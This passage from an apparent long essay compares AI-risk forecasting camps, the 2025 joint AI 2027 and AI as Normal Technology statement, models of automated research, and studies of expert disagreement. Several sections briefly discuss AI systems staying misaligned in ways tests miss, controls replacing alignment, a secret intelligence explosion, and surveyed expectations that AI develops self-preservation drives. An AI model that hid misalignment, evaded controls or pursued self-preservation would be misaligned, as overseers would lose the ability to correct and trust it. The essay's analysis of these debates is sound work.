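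The overlap was perhaps predictable, since Narayanan and Kokotajlo had found the same overlap a month earlier, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled in 2021 to find any near-term event to bet on. Also, only one author from each team was present.

Carlini drafted a statement from conversations there and elsewhere, including at a conference called The Curve. The Golden Gate Institute for AI runs The Curve to bring together people from AI companies, Washington think tanks, safety organizations and universities, who seldom mix. The other authors rewrote the draft until they were satisfied it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its six authors are Carlini, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Alexander, who had also co-written *AI 2027*, is not one of them.

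### The eleven points

| | Shared claim | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | How long that period will last |
| | 2. Strong AGI built and deployed soon would not be normal | Whether this will happen |
| | 3. AI will probably soon top most existing benchmarks | What high scores prove |
| | 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | How long the failures will last |
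| | 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | How much more |
| **Alignment** | 6. Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls can replace it |
| | 7. AI must not make important decisions or run critical systems | Whether a better-tested AI ever may |
| **Policy** | 8. Transparency, audits and safety reports are useful | Little |
| | 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Little |
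| | 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | How fast it is happening |
| | 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad | Whether one could happen |

The first two points depend almost entirely on what "strong AGI" means. By the authors' definition, an AI that matches top humans at their tasks must also learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as they do. If an AI falls short of this, people still do some work better, so those it displaces can move to that work. An AI that meets the definition would also be better than people at switching to new tasks. Anyone can accept both points without taking a position on whether such an AI will be built.

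Suppose one person gives strong AGI within ten years a 60% chance and another gives it 2%. Both are 95% sure that the world would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived. They agree on the conditional forecast, but the first puts the chance of an upheaval from strong AGI at 57% and the second at about 2%.

The two teams also think of strong AGI somewhat differently. Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is a property of a system together with its environment. They think nobody can build it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because it would need feedback from the real world, which takes time. Their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade, but their framework might still be useful if it arrived gradually. They decline to predict what the end result would be. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if their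 view allows steady progress over a few decades to something very like AGI. The objection is fair if "normal" describes what AI eventually becomes, but Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly talking about how fast it changes. The *AI 2027* team added its own reservation that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

In point 3, both sides forecast that AI will match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks in the next few years. When they name particular benchmarks and give a date of 2027 or 2028, they say only that this is possible. They disagree about what it would prove. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI could beat every programmer on a coding benchmark and still be unable to replace them at work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* treats some of the same benchmarks, including RE-Bench, as important evidence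 of how near automated AI research is. A score that both sides expect does little to settle this disagreement, a problem METR's forecasters also had with RE-Bench.

Under point 4, none of the authors would be that surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, which commits them to little. They take more of a risk when they say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that early that year people will still do most jobs and AI won't be able to discover new science independently. (The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 has already cast doubt on the last of these.) This is a real concession from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who are known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, though they agree "only barely". Their median dates for strong AGI had moved since April, from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland, and from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen.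 Someone whose median is 2030 might easily give strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor presumably give it close to none, and both can agree to "probably not".

The agreement on alignment is more substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They accept something close to premise 3, at least for the systems now expected, but they don't accept that this leads to disaster, because they expect other controls to work. In September they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The *AI 2027* team thinks such controls will work on weaker systems and fail on superhuman ones. In its rebuttal, the AI Futures Project compared such controls to a good password,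 which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. The remaining dispute is mostly over premise 5.

Point 7 has a broad heading, but its text covers only today's systems, which neither side wants in autonomous control of things like nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. Although they fear AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, the *AI 2027* authors say in a footnote that people might one day hand important decisions to AI, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge throughout.

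Points 8 and 9 are specific proposals that don't depend on any opinion about strong AGI: published safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbors for outside researchers, and technical experts in government. Nobody had to change their mind to sign them. Lifland and Kapoor had agreed on transparency and government capacity in May, and the summer rebuttal had listed several of the same policies as common to both teams. The points are useful to other people because an opponent of an audit law can no longer dismiss it as something only doomsayers want. One commenter under the essay thanked the authors for "removing ammunition" from those who treat expert disagreement as permission to abandon caution.

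Point 11 is also conditional, but it recommends an action. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI improving itself in secret would lead to superintelligence. They can still ask governments to watch for it, because the remedy is a faster flow of information out of the companies, which would impose little burden and be useful anyway. A more burdensome remedy would divide the two sides. Suppose a secret intelligence explosion would do 1,000 units of harm and some precaution would prevent half of it. Measured in the same units, someone who gives the explosion a 20% chance should accept a burden of up to 100 for the precaution, and someone who gives it 0.5% should accept at most 2.5. Both would support a precaution with a burden of 1, but only the first would support one with a burden of 50. This is probably why the essay goes no further. Kokotajlo has since gone much further. On Lawfare's *Scaling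 Laws* podcast, he discussed a proposal for the United States and China to be extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels forced to race.

### Four pictures of automated research

In January 2026, CSET published its own account of the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds, often without realizing it. The report describes four of these pictures.

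In the first scenario, progress compounds and accelerates explosively. AI initially does a little of the research and makes it perhaps 20% more productive. Better AI then does more of the work, and the boost grows to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but research is now so fast that they are soon automated too.

The second scenario has the same feedback loop, with AI doing more and more of the research, but each round of effort yields too little to sustain the next, so progress levels off early. The two scenarios differ much as a k above 1 differs from a k below 1 in Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction.

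The third picture relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 on writing code and running experiments and 40 on choosing questions and interpreting results. AI makes the first part ten times faster, so it takes 6 days. The project now takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. If the AI improves again and makes that part 100 times faster, the project takes 40.6 days. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the project would still need 40 days, so it could never be more than 2.5 times faster. Further progress depends on the part that AI can't do.

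In the fourth picture, an expanding pie, AI takes over some tasks and researchers discover that further progress needs work that nobody did before. In the example, somebody might now have to decide which of a thousand automated experiments deserve attention. The list of tasks keeps growing, whereas under Amdahl's law it is fixed and people do the tasks that remain. Research may go very fast, and people remain central to it. Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of the third and fourth pictures from a post by Kapoor, so the normal-technology side helped describe them.

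*AI 2027* contains both the first and the third. OpenBrain's superhuman coders work at 30 times human speed but make its research only four times faster, because the other work is slower. If coding took no time, a fourfold gain would mean that the other work had made up a quarter of the total. In the debate with Narayanan, Kokotajlo put the gain from a superhuman AI researcher at about 25 times, which would mean that the work it couldn't speed up had made up only 4%. The two camps can agree on the arithmetic of bottlenecks, but they disagree about whether the slow part stays slow once AI has taken over the fast part.

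A reader of the joint essay asked whether AI would count as normal technology in an intermediate case, where it does 60 to 70% of AI research by 2027 but people still have to supply the creative ideas. By Amdahl's law, automating 70% of the work could make research at most 3.3 times faster. Point 1 implies that this would be normal. *AI 2027* could be consistent with that answer, while predicting that the situation would last only until AI started having the ideas.

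All four scenarios begin the same way. If a company reports that its 100-day projects now take 46 days, it could be at the start of an explosion, at the start of a fizzle, or about to hit Amdahl's limit. Larsen and Kapoor's predictions diverge only later, which largely explains why they couldn't find a near-term disagreement when they were in the same building.

### Evidence that changes nobody's mind

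Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance, because each side can use its assumptions to explain why progress will return to the course it expects. If AI models are bad at using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress will see a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress will blame poor software tools and predict that the models will catch up as soon as the tools improve. If AI can do a growing share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress will say that this helps to automate the rest. The person who expects slow progress will say that the automated tasks were the easy ones, with clear instructions and easily checked results, so the research is only reaching its next obstacle sooner.

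Both replies are reasonable and either could be true, but people can give them whatever happens. To make the dispute testable, each person would have to say beforehand how long they could keep giving their reply. For instance, someone who says better tools will fix computer use could name a date by which the models must have caught up.

Workshop participants also disagreed about whether an AI system that automated AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought this was obvious. Others thought the system would need a lot of costly data from each new field, and that progress in many fields requires running experiments one after another. The two author teams had argued about this using the example of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the technology took over two decades to develop, since developers couldn't safely put cars that drove badly on the road to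 collect data. The AI Futures Project answered that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so slow learning is a weakness of current AI rather than an unavoidable limit. A good measure of how much data AI needs to learn a new task would bear directly on this disagreement.

Toner and colleagues rank research work by level, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, which AI would have to master to automate research fully, so clear evidence that full automation is coming may appear only shortly before it happens. In the meantime, they propose timing how quickly AI moves from one level to the next and tracking what human researchers do all day. If researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, the range of research work is expanding.

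Regardless of their forecasts, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should start preparing. The call for preparation is more useful than the agreement that an explosion is possible, which is as weak a claim as Tegmark's in Toronto, where he asked the audience only to accept that the risk was not zero.

### Common ground without a middle ground

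In the September article announcing the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a middle ground between the two accounts is surprisingly hard to find. They regard each account as a worldview with its own vocabulary and way of reading evidence. Combining parts of the two may produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They added that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about everything at once.

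Opponents can write a joint essay without adopting a middle ground, which would be a third theory in which AI is, say, half as disruptive as Kokotajlo expects. They can instead look for conclusions that both theories already support, as two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can order the same blood test. The joint essay mostly takes this approach. Its policy points follow from either view, and in its conditional statements each side describes what it would think if the other were right. The authors did not claim to have merged their views. Seven months later, at a live recording of Hard Fork (2026), Kapoor still expected AI to spread like a normal technology, and Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

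The essay is hard to reconcile with the September article on how fast AI is spreading. The essay says that the two camps' predictions for the next few years overlap substantially, and its first point describes the spread of AI through the economy as "fairly gradual". Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that the camps couldn't agree on how fast AI was already spreading, and that each was growing more certain as evidence came in. The AI Futures Project had written that AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These figures measure different things, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions from them about the same profession at roughly the same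 time.

The phrase "fairly gradual" allowed both teams to sign without settling their disagreement about doctors' use of AI. This may have been the best near-term disagreement available to them. It concerned the present, so they could have investigated it together without waiting for 2029. They could have agreed on what counts as use, including how often and for which decisions, and then surveyed a sample of doctors. The teams did promise to develop joint metrics for telling early which future is coming, and the CRUX evaluation project has since taken up that work.

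## Where the disagreement lies and why talk rarely closes it

Each exchange described so far shows where a few people disagree. Learning whether the same disagreements recur across the field requires comparing many speakers, which Koçak and colleagues did with guests on the Lex Fridman podcast.

### Design or emergence

Koçak and colleagues had two language models separately break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third reconcile their answers. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for the root disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict between premises that doesn't follow from another conflict.

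In the December 2025 version of the study, 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions made 1,118 pairs, and the models found a real disagreement in 1,072 of them. If root disagreements fell on premises at random, the two columns below would match:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28% | 37% |
| Forecasts | 15% | 27% |
| Facts | 38% | 19% |
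| Definitions | 4% | 17% |
| Values | 15% | 1% |

A revision from September 2026 runs to episode 493 and covers 209 conclusions about existential risk. In it, 40% of the root disagreements are about causes, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. Causes and forecasts together make up about two thirds in both versions. Values remain a small part, but the rise from 1% to 11% shows that their share depends a lot on the sample and the coding.

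Most of the causal disputes stem from disagreement over whether AI is designed or emergent. On the design view, AI is an artifact and its makers decide how it behaves, so the danger comes from misuse or careless engineering. On the emergence view, training produces abilities and behavior that nobody planned, and people will lose control of a system that is intelligent enough. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether people can control a superintelligence through design. The dispute concerns premises 3 and 5.

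Guests who argue about jobs disagree over whether the effects of earlier machines are a good basis for predicting those of AI. Optimists expect AI to destroy many jobs and create many more, as earlier machines did. Pessimists answer that AI could do the new jobs as well. Values and definitions matter more in disagreements about AI companions.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. In the first version, each pessimistic conclusion appears in 26 pairs, so a few guests with unusual premises can shape the result. The labels are also debatable. The models classified the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as one about facts, though it could equally be one about causes. Guests left more than 90% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy they supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad", which hardly anyone disputes. Two people who agree on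 that may still differ over how much risk is worth taking for a cure for cancer, and comparing their arguments about whether a catastrophe will happen would not reveal that difference.

The study counts against Robin Hanson's theory that people differ mainly in how strongly they side with humans against AIs, at least as far as their stated arguments go. It also suggests that the two sides need help investigating a disagreement about causes, rather than bargaining as they might have to over a disagreement about values.

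Koçak and colleagues think experiments could test some questions, such as what regulation would achieve, and could at least narrow the uncertainty about how well safeguards work. But they regard whether the danger comes from misuse or from advanced AI itself as close to a matter of axioms. That seems too pessimistic. Researchers can train systems in many ways and look for goals that nobody intended. The results would provide some evidence about how a far more capable system will behave, though they would not settle it.

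### Have the skeptics heard the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience of machine learning or AI safety, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship program as Field. He asked respondents how far they agreed with each of nine statements, which he based on common objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews.

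The answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tended to say that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned. The clusters look much like design and emergence, which Koçak and colleagues found by a quite different method.

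However, the clusters are less distinct than their names suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 4, or knew it only by name. Respondents who knew less about it were more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises.

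The evidence that better explanations would end the dispute is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Much of that correlation may come from the few safety researchers in the sample. They know the terms because of their work, and many presumably chose the work because they were already worried. A rough calculation from Field's averages gives a stronger correlation, about −0.4, between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated.

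Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some respondents therefore accepted the main idea without knowing its name.

A skeptic could reverse Field's inference and argue that people may worry about AI because they don't understand the engineering, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Neither inference is reliable, because people read more about whatever already interests or worries them.

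Field ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings and then had them rate the statements again. The readings were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that any reading had an effect. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

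Hearing the arguments seems to matter most at the beginning. At Harvard, a single evening shifted newcomers' views the most, while two months of study in the 2023 adversarial collaboration left the skeptics' median almost unchanged. Unfamiliarity may well explain part of the low concern among AI researchers in general, most of whom have never studied the subject, but LeCun, Hanson and the 2023 skeptics know the arguments and reject them.

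### Aumann's theorem and its assumptions

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why their participants stayed so far apart. Their disagreement is more puzzling in light of *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. A prior is the probability a person starts with, before learning anything in particular. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

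The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event a probability of 70% and Ben gives it 40%. Ann would say 70% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, so the event has a probability of 70% across all those situations together. The same reasoning for Ben gives 40%. But they share a prior, and one prior can't assign two probabilities to the same event across the same situations, so Ann's 70% and Ben's 40% can't both be common knowledge.

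Aumann illustrates the result with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Ann tosses it once and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. Ben tosses it once, gets tails, and puts the chance at one third. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half.

Now suppose each of them tosses the coin four times, without knowing how many tosses the other had. Ann gets three heads and Ben gets one, so their numbers are again two thirds and one third. Ann can't tell whether Ben's number rests on one toss or several, so she may trust her own tosses more. They will both revise their numbers, though perhaps not to the same value. But if they keep announcing their revised numbers, Aumann's result implies that they will end up agreeing.

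Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that it is either a 1 or a 4. Ann knows only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and Ben knows only whether it is a 4. If the card is a 1, Ann's probability is 50% and Ben's is one in three, and each can work out the other's. But Ben can't rule out a 3, and if the card were a 3, Ann would not know whether his probability was one in three or 100%. If Ben says "one in three" aloud, Ann learns nothing new, but both now know that both have ruled out the 4. Ann's probability would then drop to zero if the card were a 3, so when she repeats "50%", Ben learns that it is a 1 or a 2 and moves to 50% himself.

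In the 2023 study, participants saw each other's estimates and discussed them for two months, yet the medians ended almost 20 points apart. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore have failed.

The assumption of Aumann's theorem most likely to fail is that people share a common prior. Aumann reports an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But Aumann adds that his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. In the AI dispute, skeptics start from the view that change is slow, while concerned people start from the fate of less intelligent species,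 and neither starting point is information that one side could give the other.

Each person must also believe that the other reasons correctly. Aumann notes that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases, and he cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. In the case of AI risk, a skeptic may think that concerned people have spent too long talking to each other, and a concerned person may think that skeptics can't face a frightening conclusion. Once Ann believes that Ben's number comes from a bias, she has no reason to move towards it.

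Finally, participants have to give honest numbers for the same event. Organizers can arrange this by collecting answers privately and wording questions exactly, as the 2023 study largely did, but they can't give people a common prior. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about whether to go ahead with a project even after everyone has had a thorough briefing and a chance to deliberate together.

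### The same evidence from different starting points

Suppose a skeptic and a concerned person are honest, reason perfectly and agree on what each piece of evidence means, but have different priors. The skeptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the concerned person at 25%, which were the two groups' medians at the start of the 2023 study.

It is easiest to follow what happens in odds. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. To take account of new evidence, a person multiplies her odds by the evidence's strength, which is how many times more likely she was to see it if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both of them learn of a test result that they agree has a strength of three. Their odds become 3 to 999 and 3 to 3, or about 0.3% and 50%. Both have updated correctly, and the gap between them has doubled from 25 to 50 percentage points.

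| Shared evidence multiplies the odds by | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.03% | 10% | 10 points |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 0.3% | 50% | 50 points |
| 27 | 2.6% | 90% | 87 points |
| 333 | 25% | 99% | 74 points |

The skeptic would need evidence with a strength of 333 to reach 25%. That is more than five independent results that each triple the odds, and it would move the concerned person to 99%. Reassuring evidence, as in the top row, narrows the gap in percentage points, although neither person has persuaded the other of anything. Their odds differ by a factor of 333 in every row.

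The two sides can narrow the ratio between their odds only if they react differently to the same evidence, or if one side learns something the other already knew. The ratio did shrink somewhat in 2023, though partly because of that spring's news. The final medians of 0.12% and 20% were still about 208 times apart in odds.

A conversation also supplies more arguments than evidence. An argument can help real people because they overlook consequences of what they know, whereas the perfect reasoners in Aumann's theorem would learn nothing from one. But a listener has good reason to discount an argument, because a skilled advocate can often make a persuasive case for something false.

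### Theory and demonstration

People differ greatly in how much they discount arguments. The skeptics in 2023 trusted long theoretical arguments less than the concerned participants did, and the podcast guests showed a similar pattern. In arguments about existential risk, facts made up almost half of the optimists' premises, while pessimists relied more than optimists did on causes and forecasts.

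Field connects his clusters to a distinction made by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take Steinhardt's engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems they already have, including minor ones that may get worse. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about things no current system could do.

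Such a difference alone can produce the whole gap. Suppose two people read the five-premise argument and neither finds a mistake in it. They agree the risk is 50% if the argument is sound and 0.1% if it contains an error they missed. One thinks half of all such arguments are sound, which puts her estimate of the risk at about 25%. The other thinks one in 200 is, which puts his at about 0.35%. Going through the premises again would not help them, because they don't disagree about any particular premise.

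It would be more useful for the two camps to ask how often long arguments about unprecedented events have turned out to be right. In 1939, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, whose case Bostrom and colleagues describe, noticed how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases and realized that a chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion. By contrast, one of Field's respondents objected to a reading that extrapolated from a graph, pointing out that anyone who extends Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) far enough will predict impossibly small ones. Rotblat's inference was short and began with a measurement, so it may not tell us much about a chain of five premises. A large collection of past cases, chosen by people from both camps, would tell us more.

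Skeptics have a point when they ask for demonstrations, since mistakes are harder to hide in an experiment than in a long argument. But nobody can demonstrate human extinction beforehand, so skeptics should say what lesser demonstration they would accept. Skeptics also rely on theory. When LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jets, he is generalizing from earlier machines to one that nobody has built.

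### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

A single probability also doesn't show how much a person thinks she knows. Aumann's coin tossers had this problem, because "two thirds" could come from one toss or from four. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

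Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, you might estimate the chance of a star at one in three. Lohn instead uses two numbers. Belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a star, is 1/6 because only one side definitely has one. Plausibility, the degree to which the evidence allows for a star, is 4/6 because up to four sides could have one. The gap between the two comes from ignorance about the unseen sides.

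For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% into evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out. He then shows how a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% could think equally well of the case for catastrophe:

| | Skeptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.05% |
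| Evidence against it | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |

If the actual disagreement were like Lohn's example, most of the conversations in earlier sections would have been about the wrong thing. The skeptics of 2023 spent much of their time reading the case for concern, but both groups would already have agreed on how strong that case was. They should have examined the case against catastrophe and how much anyone can know about it.

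Nobody has asked the two groups Lohn's questions, so these figures show only what is possible. Lohn infers from the groups' explanations that they probably also disagree about the evidence for catastrophe. His method also has problems, some of which he acknowledges. Experts would still have to assign numbers to something unknowable, and they have had less practice with these numbers than with probabilities.

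Different ways of combining experts' judgments also give very different answers. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both leave the remaining probability uncommitted, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is about 4% or 3%, depending on the rule. Plausibility can mislead too, because it is 100% when there is no evidence either way, however far-fetched the danger. And an official deciding how much to spend on a precaution still needs a way to turn Belief and Plausibility into a single figure.

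Two people can use the questions in a conversation without doing this arithmetic. If a skeptic says that the evidence for catastrophe is weak but so is the evidence against it, her opponent learns more than he would from an estimate of "0.1%".

### Critics who reject the question

Critics who call the topic a distraction from present harms would object to Lohn's questions as much as to a request for p(doom). When Field asked about misconceptions, one respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". This view could easily be absent from the podcast study, which compared optimists and pessimists who were both discussing whether a catastrophe will happen. The study's finding that values matter little therefore applies to people who accept that question, but a dispute over which problems deserve attention is at least partly about values.

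The objection makes a testable factual claim. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who hear it should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to such talk and found that it made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether such talk diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The overview also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

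The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is harder to dismiss for institutions than for individuals. A voter can worry about extinction and biased lending at once, but a legislative committee has to divide its hearing time between them. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the claim that the prominence of technology executives in the debate distracts from present harms. They reply that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brand. But some harms don't affect a company's brand. If an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn why, and the bank's reputation won't suffer. Critics and people worried about extinction could study the question together by counting hearings, grants and regulators' staff before and after extinction became a public topic in 2023.

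Other writers try to connect the two concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned AGI. For example, widespread AI-made misinformation could make it harder for governments to cooperate in a nuclear crisis. The paper proposes how this could happen and leaves estimates of likelihood to later work. Its argument gives people who care about extinction a reason to work on present harms. It is less likely to persuade the critics, because it treats those harms as important partly for their effect on extinction, and the critics think they matter enough already.

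People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. The November 2025 joint statement took this approach to audits and transparency, and it could also work with people who would never sign a sentence about superintelligence. Someone worried about biased lending and someone worried about an AI takeover can both support independent audits of AI systems. But auditors have limited time, and a test for bias in loan decisions is very different from a test for whether a model deceives its developers. The two can help pass an audit law without discussing extinction, but they will probably have to discuss it when somebody decides what the auditors should test first.

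## Checking the exchanges against later events

Most of the evidence so far is what people said about their own beliefs. Several exchanges also produced forecasts with dates, and some of those dates have passed. Anyone can check these forecasts without judging whether a participant was being polite, stubborn or forgetful.

### The forecasts of 2022

Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

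In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of its tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. It lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

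| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, though they too thought each outcome less likely than not. On each question, they gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that probably explains most of each result, so the four together are not much stronger evidence than a single question would be.

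Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because superforecasters did better on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. A skeptic could therefore say that AI experts were just optimistic about their own field and happened to be right.

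Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't occur, or about quantities that change slowly.

The organizers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various existential risks was close to zero. Neither the concerned participants nor the skeptics can therefore claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

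This was a weak test of the AI dispute, however. Someone who generally expects little to change will score well on bioweapons and carbon capture and badly on AI, and their average score hides the difference. Concerned people say that expecting little change usually works but fails for AI. Testing that requires comparing people's estimates of AI risk with their accuracy on AI questions alone, and four results that all reflect the same surprise are too few. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

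### The olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano had finally found in 2021 that they gave different odds on this same gold medal. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and wrote a rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

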